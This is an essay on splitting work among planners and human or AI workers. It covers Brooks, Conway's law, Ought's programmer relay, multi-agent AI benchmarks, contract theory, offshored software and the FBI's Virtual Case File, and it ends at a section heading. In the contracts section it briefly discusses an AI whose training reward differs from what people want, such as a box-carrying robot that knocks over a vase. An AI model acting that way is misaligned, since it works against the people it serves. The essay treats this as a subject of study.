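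Brooks's most persuasive evidence is a mistake of his own. The manager of ten architects told him that they could write the operating system's specifications in ten months, three months more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said that his people could do it on time and would otherwise have nothing to do. Brooks gave them the job. The specifications were still three months late, and they were much worse. Brooks estimated that their lack of conceptual integrity added a year to the debugging. Few managers have described such an expensive mistake so frankly, but it is a single case, and Brooks had already drawn his conclusion from it when he gave the estimate.

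Having one person plan the work and pass the pieces to AI workers is much like the arrangement Brooks recommended. If 200 workers deal only with the planner, there are 200 links, instead of the 19,900 there would be if every worker dealt with every other. But the planner has to notice whenever one piece must take account of something in another, and pass it on. Brooks wished he had trusted the design to experienced architects, who had asked for ten months.

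### Conway's law and firms that could not see a new division

The programmer Melvin Conway observed in 1968 that organisations tend to produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. Two components usually work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, so components whose designers never talk are unlikely to fit. But a manager has to form the design groups before design begins, from a provisional idea of the parts. A poor first guess about how to divide the problem can therefore end up in the finished product.

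Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of how closely the links between people match the links between the parts they work on. Of the 50 that looked for this match in firms and industries, 70% found a clear match, 22% a partial match and 8% no match. Leo (2019), in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, considers the research inconsistent on the related idea that modular products go with modular organisations. Conway's law probably describes a strong tendency.

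Another 64 of the studies examined how well firms performed. In ten of them, firms did badly because they had divided their work to suit a supposedly modular product before they knew how its parts depended on each other. Colfer and Baldwin call this premature modularisation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, Ford moved quickly to hand the design of whole car modules to suppliers, and failed. Hyundai went more slowly, working through the dependencies, and seemed to be succeeding. In 20 other studies, firms made sure they knew more than their own tasks required, and all of those firms did well. However, scholars like to study successful firms, so similar firms that failed may be missing from the sample.

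A division that once worked can also mislead people later. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied the makers of machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They found that leading firms repeatedly lost their position when a new generation of machines connected familiar components differently, which they called architectural innovation. Kasper made machines that pressed the patterned mask against the wafer. When Canon brought out a machine that held the two slightly apart, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They knew all the components, but they had organised their work and attention around the old connections, and they missed that the mechanism for setting the gap now affected much of the rest of the machine.

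A person who splits a hard problem along a field's usual lines runs the same risk, because the workers will mostly answer the questions that follow from that division.

### Open source as a counterexample

Open-source software, which anyone may read and modify, looks like strong evidence against both Brooks and Conway. Thousands of people who have never met have built operating systems and other large programs. Colfer and Baldwin's review includes 18 studies that looked for Conway's pattern in open projects, and ten of them did not find it. In FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, programmers in different parts of the world worked on the same module on the same day.

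They can do this because the program contains much of the information they need. A contributor can read the current version, change it and see what happens, and the others can undo the change if it causes trouble. Because contributors can learn the state of the work by looking at it, they need fewer of Brooks's n(n − 1)/2 conversations. Parnas's strict information hiding also becomes less necessary, since contributors can look inside any module.

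But many open projects have something like Brooks's architects. Colfer and Baldwin describe a common arrangement in which most people contribute to small, local components, while a few core contributors look after the larger components and the system as a whole. The core contributors talk to each other often and work out a shared vision. Eric Raymond, who promoted open development as an alternative to Brooks's approach, conceded that a project can hardly begin that way and that somebody first has to write a program that runs. Linux, the best-known success, also followed the design of Unix, which programmers had understood for two decades.

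The browser company Netscape had a similar experience when it released its browser's code as the Mozilla project. Outside developers rejected the code as too complicated, and a team at Netscape then redesigned it to do the same things with a more modular structure. The team found better places to divide the program by working on an existing version. Brooks's advice to build one version to throw away rests on a similar idea.

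Open source is a good reason to doubt that all work must pass through a few minds. It is weaker evidence that a project can do without anyone who understands the whole. It is little evidence that people can work well when they see only their own piece, because open-source contributors can read everything.

### How people choose a split

These cases concern experts and large organisations. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues studied how ordinary people divide a small problem. The study had 806 participants who met its main criteria, which the researchers set before collecting the data. Each participant learned to navigate one of 30 networks, each with eight places connected in various ways, and then said which place they would use as a subgoal on the way from one given place to another.

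Correa and colleagues proposed that people choose subgoals that keep the route short and the planning effort low. This theory predicted participants' answers better than competing theories of what a good split should achieve. An even better predictor was the simple rule of choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places. Participants who used subgoals more often also tended to take shorter routes. So people seem to be quite good at finding sensible places to divide a problem, at least in small networks.

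They also knew almost everything about the problem. Before the questions about subgoals, every participant had made 30 practice journeys, not counting some very short ones. During a journey the screen showed only the connections from the current place, but participants regularly saw the full map between journeys. In the second half of practice, they took the shortest possible route on 79% of these journeys. The researchers excluded people who still took very inefficient routes, and 203 of the remaining participants said they had drawn or photographed the map. The experiment therefore measured how people divide a problem they have already learned to solve.

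Correa and colleagues also point out that finding the best split by trying every possibility takes more computation than solving the task. The search can be worthwhile if people reuse the split for many journeys across the same network, but a person with a single new problem would use it only once. Rules of thumb reduce the computation, but someone who has never travelled through the network cannot know which places lie on many routes.

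People do not have to choose the whole split in advance. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, object that Correa and colleagues' model commits the planner to a complete sequence of subgoals at the start. They simulated planners that chose and built one section of a tower at a time, using blocks they could not move once placed. Planners that considered only the next section got stuck on 68% of the towers, because a section that was easy to build could make the rest impossible. Planners that also considered the section after it got stuck on only 17%, though they had to compare about ten times as many possible sections. Even the planners that got stuck knew the exact shape of the finished tower.

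## What a worker who sees only one piece cannot know

Unlike the simulated tower builders, a worker who is given one subtask usually does not know what the finished work should look like and depends on what the planner tells them.

In a simple model, a planner who sees the whole context writes the worker a message of limited length, and the worker's answer depends only on that message. If two different contexts lead the planner to write the same message, the worker will give the same answer in both. If the right answers differ, the worker will be wrong in at least one. A message of b bits, each a 0 or a 1, can take 2ᵇ forms, so the worker can tell apart at most 2ᵇ contexts.

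For example, a planner tells a worker that a 25-year-old vegetarian runner wants to take a supplement containing 65 milligrams of iron a day, and asks whether this is sensible. In T₁ the runner is healthy. In T₂ the runner has haemochromatosis, an inherited condition in which the body absorbs too much iron, so the supplement could do harm. If the planner leaves out the runner's health, even a brilliant worker cannot tell which case applies. The worker could ask, or check the runner's medical records if it has access. Either would in effect make the message longer and let the worker help decide what goes into it.

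### Two calendars

A long context does not always need a long message. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how much people have to tell each other to work something out when each holds only part of the information. Suppose Ana and Tom each have a calendar with 500 half-hour slots marked free or busy.

Ana and Tom can check whether their calendars are identical with a very short exchange. Beforehand, they agree on a list of random selections of slots, where each slot has a 50% chance of being in each selection. For each selection, Ana counts her busy slots and tells Tom whether the number is odd or even, and Tom compares that with his own count. If the calendars are identical, the results always match. If the calendars differ anywhere, the results differ half the time, because adding or removing a slot where the calendars differ changes whether the results match.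 After 20 selections, the chance of having missed a difference is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Ana has sent 20 bits, and 20 would also be enough for 500,000 slots.

Finding out whether they share a free slot is much harder. Suppose Ana sends one message, and Tom must always be able to work out the answer from it. She then needs a different message for every calendar she might have. If two calendars led to the same message, Tom could not tell them apart, and he would give the wrong answer for one of them if his only free slot was one where they differ. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible calendars, so the message needs 500 bits, as many as the whole calendar. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that even if Ana and Tom talk back and forth and accept a small chance of error, the number of bits they need in the worst case grows in proportion to the length of the calendar.

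Most pairs of calendars are easier to match than the worst case. If Ana and Tom are each free half the time at random and she names ten of her free slots, the chance that none of them suits him is 1 in 1,024. If she knows that he is free only on Tuesday at three, she can use a single bit to tell him whether she is free then. So the length of the message depends partly on how much the sender knows about what the receiver needs. The manager with the fading batteries could have helped the chemistry worker with one sentence about the higher voltage in the new charging schedule, but had no way of knowing which of the year's events at the company the worker needed to hear about.

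The worker also has to report an answer. Rafael Harth suggests that a real subproblem is one whose useful result is short. A chess player who studies a position for an hour forms many ideas that are hard to explain to someone else. But if asked whether a particular bishop move is good, the same player may only need to say that it is terrible. A reader objected that long results do no harm when there is a simple rule for combining them. This is true of the calendars, since a computer that has both can immediately find a common slot. Short answers matter most when somebody has to understand them to combine them.

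### Ought's relay of programmers

In autumn 2018, Ought tested how well people can work from each other's handovers, and published the results in 2020. The 103 programmers who volunteered worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had not seen the work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player found the correct answer, which the website could check automatically.

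The players spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. Ought thought that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would be enough for 32 problems. But the players divided their time among all 40, so the average problem got about seven turns, or 72 minutes, and only 25 had more than five people working on them. Some of the unfinished relays might have succeeded if they had gone on longer.

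The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. They made substantial progress, but an error in one line of code remained until the end. The program recorded which digits a number had used, but it wrongly marked the first digit as unused, so a number such as 9876543210 would seem to lack a 9. Ought thinks this error probably contributed to the failure, because the players could hardly find it in such a large program with ten minutes each. In another relay, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

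One participant later said that, on taking over a puzzle, they could sometimes understand it quickly and carry on from the last player's work. At other times they found a ten-page document of everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and reading it took their whole ten minutes. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained step. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. But finding an error often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

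The players began to organise their handovers without being told to. They labelled their notes to show others what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. Ought therefore thought that experienced teams might do much better. It did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at this kind of puzzle in a relay than alone. One of the organisers added that they could not tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame. Ought then moved from the relay to work in which each person sees only one branch of a tree of questions, including an experiment on judging arguments step by step.

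### Context not sent, not read or not written down

A worker can lack context because the planner did not send it, as in the battery case. The relay is poor evidence about this kind of loss, because every player could open all the notes and all the code. Its players mostly lacked context because they could not read the information in time or because nobody had written down what they needed, such as what the last player had been about to try. The participant compared this to returning to one's own project after a break and finding that the notes do not explain what to do next.

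AI workers have less trouble with reading time. A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and many models can now take in far more than ten pages within seconds. Workers in the relay had ten minutes for both reading and working, but a planner can give an AI a short task and still let it read the whole plan first. Long context windows also reduce the damage from context that the planner did not think to send, since the planner can send every document on file instead of guessing which ones matter. But the worker then has to recognise the relevant sentence among thousands of others, and it still lacks any context that nobody has written down.

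A model may also use a long text less well than a short one. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, analyse this with a more detailed version of the handover model, in which a chain of AI workers pass messages to each other. They prove that a chain whose workers pass on everything can do whatever a single agent can, so dividing the work makes a difference only through what the messages leave out. Leaving out material can help the next worker by removing distractions, but it can also remove something the worker needs. Yu and colleagues write the gain from dividing the work as

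G = H(M | m) − βΔ

where M is everything the earlier worker saw and did, and m is the message. H(M | m) measures how much of M the message leaves out, and Δ measures how much of the lost information was relevant to the next task. The weight β is larger for more capable models, which are better at finding what they need in a long text and so gain less when somebody shortens it.

To test this, Yu and colleagues compared two arrangements that split the task the same way and had the same step limit. In one, a single agent kept the full record of earlier subtasks. In the other, separate workers received only a message from the worker before them. The table shows how many percentage points the score changed with separate workers.

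| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | Where the object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Wide web searches | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | Little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Prices and product details | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office tasks | Exact names, times and earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
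| Travel plans, strict requirements | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

Separate workers did better on tasks where a short message could hold everything that mattered. The strongest model gained little from using separate workers, and did much worse with them on travel plans that had to meet requirements across the whole trip. But it was strong only compared with the other two, and three models are weak evidence of a trend. Yu and colleagues also judged how much each task's messages had to contain by looking at the task, and did not measure β. The results therefore support the direction of their argument more than the exact formula.

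Splitting the household chores into subtasks did not help by itself. All three models scored between 5.9 and 19.4 points lower when a single agent received the list of subtasks than when it received only the original task. Yu and colleagues also warn that in a long chain, a message can contain everything the next worker needs but leave out something a later worker will need.

### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

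In June 2025, two AI companies reached apparently opposite conclusions about sharing context. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". A day later, Anthropic explained how it had built a research tool out of several agents.

In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition co-founder Walden Yan gives the example of agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent makes the background with its green pipes and another makes the bird. Each knows only what the main agent told it, so the first makes something like a Mario background and the second draws a bird from a different game. Yan recommends giving every agent the full record of what the others have seen and done. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, quotes Cognition's rule as "share full agent traces, not just individual messages".

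Yan does not think sharing the record is enough when agents work at the same time. Each agent makes many small decisions as it works, such as what style to use or how other code should call its own, and these may conflict. A long context window cannot prevent this, because the agents have not yet made the decisions when the planner hands out the tasks. Yan's solution was to have one agent do the work in order and a second model condense the record when it gets too long. Yan accepted helpers that only read code and reported what they found.

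Anthropic's tool has a lead agent that sends several others to search for information. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that it scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's own research test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that an agent looking up one company's board doesn't need to know who sits on another's, whereas the bird and the pipes have to match in style and scale even if both agents have read the full task. The two companies had mostly studied different kinds of problem.

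Part of Anthropic's improvement may also have come from doing more work. *Evaluating the Hype* quotes Anthropic's figures that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens (pieces of text) as an ordinary chat, and a system of several agents uses about 15 times as many as a chat. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in results on a test of web browsing.

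### Comparisons with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed most of this advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and groups the same computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with workers who had no contact with each other, workers who debated as equals, workers under a coordinating agent, and groups that combined debate with coordination.

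On financial analysis, a single agent averaged 34.9% and a group with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, which is 80.8% higher in relative terms. The workers could research regulatory news, company filings and business operations separately, and the coordinator could combine their findings. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent averaged 56.8%, and all four groups did worse. The best group averaged 34.6%. Workers who had no contact with each other averaged 17.0%, a relative drop of 70% from the single agent's score.

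Missing context was probably not the main problem in the Minecraft tasks, judging from the records. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A coordinator divided the same task into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and making the wall. But looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory, so only the worker who made the wall was necessary. The groups used up their budget on messages about a task that had only a few steps. A group with a larger budget might have done better, but a single agent could already do the task.

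Using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all the tasks and types of group, but some gains and losses were large. On software repairs, all the groups did worse than a single agent, by between 2% and 15%. This fits Yan's view of coding, although Kim and colleagues used only 20 repairs for each combination of model and group, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

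Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is a tendency at best. Single agents succeeded on 62.9% of the office tasks, and debating workers still did 5.6% better. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet groups with a coordinator did 19% worse. The number of agents also matters. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of adding AI agents levelled off or reversed as the group grew.

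### What Cognition changed in 2026

In April 2026, Cognition said that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for some purposes. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the new approach is that only one agent at a time should write code, while others advise, search or criticise.

One of the new agents reviews Devin's code without having seen the instructions or the work that led to it. It finds an average of two errors in each batch of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition thinks the missing context helps the reviewer, because it has to work out what the code does from the code itself and may question a mistake that the user asked for. It also has less text to process than an agent that has been working for hours. Devin, which knows what the user wants, then decides which criticisms to act on. ZenML gives no figures for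 a reviewer with the full context, so it is unclear how much withholding context helps. Still, a planner may have good reason to give less context to the worker who checks something than to the worker who writes it.

Cognition also let a small, cheap model ask a more capable one for advice. The first version was not good enough, because the small model often failed to identify when it needed help or what to ask. Passing on its whole record with a broad question, such as "what should I do?", worked better than asking a narrow one. If the small model had overlooked an important file, the best reply was to tell it to read the file and ask again. A person who knows less about a field than their AI workers could likewise ask them a broad question and hand over everything on file.

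For jobs that take a week or so, one Devin now divides the work among other Devins and combines the results. Cognition has not worked out how one of these workers should pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing. It expects training to help, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would rely less on elaborate instructions to make agents cooperate. Training could teach a worker to report anything surprising, but in the battery case the software worker knew that the new schedule raised the voltage and would have had no reason to find this surprising unless it also knew about the additive.

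## What written task descriptions leave out: software and research contracts

Companies gave work to outsiders who lacked context long before they could give it to AI. They usually describe the work in a contract, and economists have studied for decades why such descriptions have gaps.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, and hardly any real contract does.

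People leave some situations out of contracts because they don't foresee them, and others because describing them all would take more effort than it is worth. They also leave out conditions that a court could not verify. For instance, a contract might not require a software company to put its best programmers on a job, because a judge would have trouble finding out who they are.

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied who should decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. In their theory, the right to decide should go to the side whose decisions outside the contract affect their joint profit more. If that side is the person doing the work, the owner may do best to sell them the business.

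### A worker with no interests of its own

Much of this theory assumes that the two sides want different things. But even if the worker is an AI that only tries to do what the person intends, the person writing the description still cannot foresee everything, and thinking through every case still takes time. The person may also leave a gap on purpose and fill it when the first results come in, as people do when they plan to renegotiate a contract.

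Other reasons for leaving things out of a contract no longer apply when the worker is an AI without interests of its own. People sometimes avoid a subject in negotiations because raising it would reveal something the other side could use against them, but such an AI has nothing to bargain for. The person doesn't need a court either, but still has to be able to tell whether the work is acceptable, since a well-meaning worker can be wrong. The AI also doesn't need a share of the profit to make an effort, so the main reason to leave unforeseen decisions to it is that it may know more. A person who keeps all these decisions for safety gives up that advantage.

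But we cannot safely assume that an AI has no interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if an AI's training reward differs from what people want, the AI and the person are in effect playing against each other.

Their main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and then finds a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human mover with the same contract will walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer, a court and most other people would blame her for breaking it. Since 2018, language models have learned a lot of this shared background from human writing, so they can fill many such gaps. But the right choice can also depend on facts that general knowledge doesn't include, such as what is in the boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that breaking the vase might be right if the boxes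 contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients.

### Sticky information

The person could tell the worker what is in the boxes, but other information is harder to pass on. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel of MIT calls information sticky if it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. A bank clerk's sense of which late payments deserve a phone call is probably sticky, unlike the bank's list of branches.

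If all the sticky information a problem requires is in one place, people tend to solve the problem there. If it is in two places, the work may move back and forth between them. When moving the work is expensive, people sometimes split the problem so that each part needs sticky information from only one place. They may also invest in making the information easier to move, for example by writing it down, as programmers now do in specification files for coding assistants.

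An earlier paper, von Hippel's *Task Partitioning* (1990), is about where to put the boundaries between tasks. A boundary in the wrong place forces people on both sides to keep solving problems together. Von Hippel proposes that planners can often predict where this will happen, and then change the task specifications or make it easier to work together across the boundary.

The manager with the fading batteries divided the work according to where the sticky information was, but still missed the fault. So this approach works well only if the planner can also predict which tasks will affect each other.

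### Six software projects sent to India

In *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (2008), Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl studied how much work it takes to pass on such information. They conducted 27 interviews about six projects that a large German financial company had given to Indian suppliers. They looked for extra costs, meaning the time, effort and resources the client spent beyond its payments to the supplier.

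The client incurred these costs when its staff specified and designed the software, taught the supplier about the company, coordinated the two sides' work and checked the results. The costs were generally highest in projects that required a lot of knowledge about this client.

| Project | Knowledge of the client required | Extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High |
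| Building a billing system for corporate customers | High | High |
| Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a heavily customised payment package | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining corporate customers' access to electronic payments | Medium | Low |
| Building a web portal with financial information | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The current-account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that the department using it no longer knew about. The documentation was enormous but still had gaps. The client had expected the supplier to do 60% of the work, but one of its managers said the client ended up doing 70%.

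When a supplier lacks knowledge of a client's business, the client can teach the supplier or write instructions so detailed that the supplier does not need that knowledge. The second approach is closer to giving AI short tasks. Dibbern and colleagues expected it to work badly where the supplier needed a lot of client-specific knowledge, because much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down. The payment platform case supports this. Outside consultants wrote detailed specifications, yet the client's staff still had to explain the same things repeatedly. The project manager estimated that 60% of the knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads.

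On the billing project, the supplier wrote the functional specifications itself, and the client's staff inspected them and found many gaps. The client eventually took back all the work except the programming.

Conflicting interests explain little of this. Dibbern and colleagues found that the suppliers' staff were motivated but often did not understand what the client needed, so an AI with no self-interest could cause many of the same costs. The clearest sign of self-interest was in staffing. Suppliers assigned inexperienced people and sometimes moved them to other clients once they had learned the job, so the client had to start teaching again. An AI that starts every task without any memory of the last one has a similar effect.

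Maintaining the corporate customers' payment access took a medium amount of client-specific knowledge but caused few extra costs, partly because the supplier's project leader already knew the client's systems from another project. On the current-account project, the client's manager discovered misunderstandings only when the supplier's staff had to explain the material back. You could test a specification for an AI worker the same way, by having the AI explain it back before starting work.

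The company did not record the hours its staff spent, so the researchers rated the costs as low, medium or high based on what people told them. They studied only one client and did not compare these projects with similar ones done inside the company, where people also have to explain things to each other. The ranking of the projects is therefore more informative than any estimate of how much the gaps cost.

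### Which drug trials companies keep

Azoulay (2004), in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries*, studied a larger number of cases in another industry. Drug companies test new medicines on patients at many hospitals and clinics. Clinical monitors oversee these sites, check that the data match the patients' records and deal with problems. A company can use its own monitors or hire a contract research organisation.

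Much of the monitors' work is checking data in predefined categories, but they can also discover things that nobody thought to ask about. In a trial of a drug for pulmonary hypertension, a life-threatening condition, enrolment was very slow. The monitors noticed that most of the delay was at private clinics and found out why. Patients needed a lung biopsy to qualify for the trial. University hospitals could give them the result the same day, but the clinics had to send samples to an outside laboratory, which took several days. The team replaced the biopsy with a special type of X-ray, and enrolment improved greatly. A contract could have required monitors to report delays, but it could hardly have required them to check how long biopsy results took.

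Azoulay examined 6,826 clinical trials by 53 companies between 1995 and 1999. The companies outsourced the monitoring of about 17% of them and were more likely to keep it in-house when they hoped to learn something new from the trial. Azoulay used the share of sites at academic medical centres as an indicator of such trials, because interviews suggested that companies chose academic doctors when they wanted to learn more about a drug or disease. For an otherwise average trial, raising this share from 61% to 100% lowered the chance of outsourcing from 17.3% to 14.0%. Companies outsourced only about 9% of the earliest-stage cancer trials, which are scientifically complex, but 34% of ulcer trials.

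The difference is modest, and companies still outsourced many trials that required new knowledge. The data show only what the companies chose, not whether the outsourced trials went worse.

Azoulay explains the choice mainly by incentives. The research organisations judged their monitors on things they could count, such as how fast the monitors resolved errors in the data, and often had them work for several clients at once. Drug companies kept a monitor on one project or drug and based bonuses and promotions on managers' judgement. A manager at a large drug company said its contracts listed the supplier's duties line by line, so "Anything beyond the contract you do not get."

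Training can affect an AI worker in much the same way that a bonus affects a human one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that training an AI only on the measurable part of a job may make it worse at the rest. A planner can still ask an AI worker to report anything odd without paying extra for it. Whether the worker recognises what is odd depends on how much it knows about the trial, which gives an advantage to a monitor who has worked on the same drug for years.

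### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The team in the pulmonary hypertension trial knew what it wanted and had to correct one requirement, but the FBI started a much larger project without knowing what it wanted. Its agents kept their case files on paper and used an obsolete database. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), the FBI at first planned only to give the database a web interface. This was part of a wider programme called Trilogy, which also included new computers and networks.

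After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI decided to build an entirely new system, the Virtual Case File. Between January and June 2002, its staff met the contractors to work out what the system should do. Agents would enter every case electronically, so that a single search could find everything about it. They could add photographs and scanned documents, and link a summons in Philadelphia to a fraud case in New York. The discovery that FBI agent Robert Hanssen was a spy also led to stricter security requirements. One project manager estimated that the scope of Trilogy as a whole grew by about 80%.

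The contractor, SAIC, delivered the first of three planned versions in December 2003. The FBI refused to accept it and listed 17 problems. By March 2004, FBI staff considered all 17 solved, but the system still needed significant work on security and records management. So fixing every listed problem did not make the system usable.

Outside engineers who reviewed the design found 37 basic flaws. For example, one server's backup was directly below it, so a spilled can of soda could have destroyed both. A specification that only called for a backup server would have allowed this. The engineers thought the FBI had concentrated too much on what the system should do for its users, and that it should have been a customer who knew enough to direct the technical work as well.

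By the end of 2004, the FBI had only a prototype. It let supervisors approve documents electronically and then loaded them into the old database, but staff still had to keep paper files. The FBI had committed $170 million to the project, nearly $51 million more than its first estimate. It cancelled the Virtual Case File in March 2005, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-Acquisition Planning for and Controls over the Sentinel Case Management System* (2006).

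Unclear requirements were only one of the causes, although the auditors considered them among the most important. Fifteen people had held key IT management jobs on Trilogy in about three years, and the FBI had tried to coordinate its suppliers without an experienced integrator, a problem that other large projects have also had. The auditors also found that FBI staff did not know SAIC's scheduling software and so could not judge whether its schedule was realistic. (The FBI agreed that it did not know the software but said it could still check the schedule.)

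Economists distinguish between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to put a decision into practice. The FBI had the right to decide what SAIC should build, but often lacked the knowledge to use that right. A person who keeps control of the goal and the plan while AI does the work could end up in the same position.

### Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

FBI managers put much of the blame on the use of a cost-plus contract, which paid the supplier's costs plus a fee and set no firm milestones or penalties. One project manager recommended fixed prices for future projects, but added that the FBI would first have to define its requirements much more fully.

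*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) compares fixed-price and cost-plus contracts. Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps any savings and so has a strong reason to work efficiently, but the two sides have to renegotiate whenever the client changes the design. A cost-plus contract makes changes easier but gives the supplier less reason to save money. The client can avoid some changes by paying for a more complete design at the start.

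Suppose a building costs $1,000,000 at a fixed price and $1,150,000 under a cost-plus contract. Negotiating each change adds $30,000 under the fixed-price contract and nothing under cost-plus. (These figures are invented.) With eight changes, the fixed-price building costs $1,240,000, so cost-plus is cheaper. If the client spends another $50,000 on the design and that cuts the changes to two, the fixed-price building costs $1,110,000, which is less than cost-plus. But for a complicated building, the better design might cost $200,000 and still leave five changes, bringing the fixed-price total to $1,350,000. Bajari and Tadelis likewise conclude that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects.

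Changes can be expensive even for familiar work. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimate that adapting highway paving contracts costs an average of about 10% of the winning bid.

If this theory is right, a fixed price would probably not have saved the Virtual Case File. The FBI would have had to renegotiate every time it discovered a new requirement, or accept a system that met the old ones. Contractors who advised the FBI thought weak government management had done more harm than the contract terms.

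Someone who gives tasks to AI has an easier choice. The AI does not haggle over changes or inflate its costs to earn a larger fee, so the person can start with a rough description and correct it often. An incomplete description then does much less harm than it did at the FBI, as long as the person notices what is missing before other work depends on it.

### What the client had to know

The FBI soon succeeded with a much smaller system, which its staff use to write intelligence reports and share them with other agencies. It listed the requirements, ranked them by priority and froze them before development began. The system took six months and cost $350,000. But it was far simpler than the Virtual Case File, and the FBI adapted it from a secure system it already had, so it knew roughly what to build. The auditors recommended freezing the critical requirements for the next case management system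 too, but freezing them only helps if they are right.

More supervision does not replace this knowledge either. The FBI's next attempt at a case management system, Sentinel, had tighter project management and at least 18 oversight bodies. In a case study for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Lerner describes how this oversight did not prevent further costly failures.

Clients had to know what the finished product had to do and which facts about their own business the supplier could not guess. For a project like the Virtual Case File, they also needed enough technical knowledge to ask where the backup server would be. They did not need to know how to do the work themselves. The German company's web portal caused relatively few extra costs, although the company relied on one supplier to analyse the requirements and another to design and program the portal. The programmers needed only a basic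 understanding of the financial data and did not have to know how the rates were calculated.

No single person at the German company knew enough to write a complete specification for the current-account system. The company's managers had hoped the supplier could recover the missing business rules by analysing the old program with its own tools, but the supplier still depended heavily on the company's staff. An AI good at reading old code might recover many more of the rules today, but someone at the bank would still have to decide which ones the new system should keep.

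## Checking each piece without seeing the whole

Checking off all 17 listed problems with the Virtual Case File did not give the FBI a usable system. To be useful, the checks on the pieces of a split have to meet two conditions:

1. Somebody can apply each check without knowing the whole context.
2. If every piece passes its check, the whole is right.

A split can easily meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose an AI drafts a profile of a chief executive named Lind that reads: "Lind took over in 2019. Profits doubled the following year." One checker confirms the date in the company register and another the profits in the accounts. Neither needs to know anything else about the company, and both sentences pass. But readers will think that Lind turned the company around, when profits rose because its main competitor's factory had burned down. An editor could instead ask one checker whether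 the passage gives a fair picture of Lind's work. A passage that passes this check is right, but the checker has to learn the company's history first.

Even the simple checks need some context, since "Profits doubled the following year" does not name the company or the year. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), on checking a text one claim at a time, therefore requires each claim to make sense alone and keep its original meaning. *Truthful AI* (2021) also recommends evaluating claims individually, but adds that evaluators must know the earlier claims, because these can contradict a later claim or change how evaluators read it.

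The editor could also add a small check of whether the two sentences, if true, together show that Lind raised the profits. A checker who doesn't know about the fire can still see that they don't. Ought included a step like this when it tested whether people can judge an argument in pieces.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

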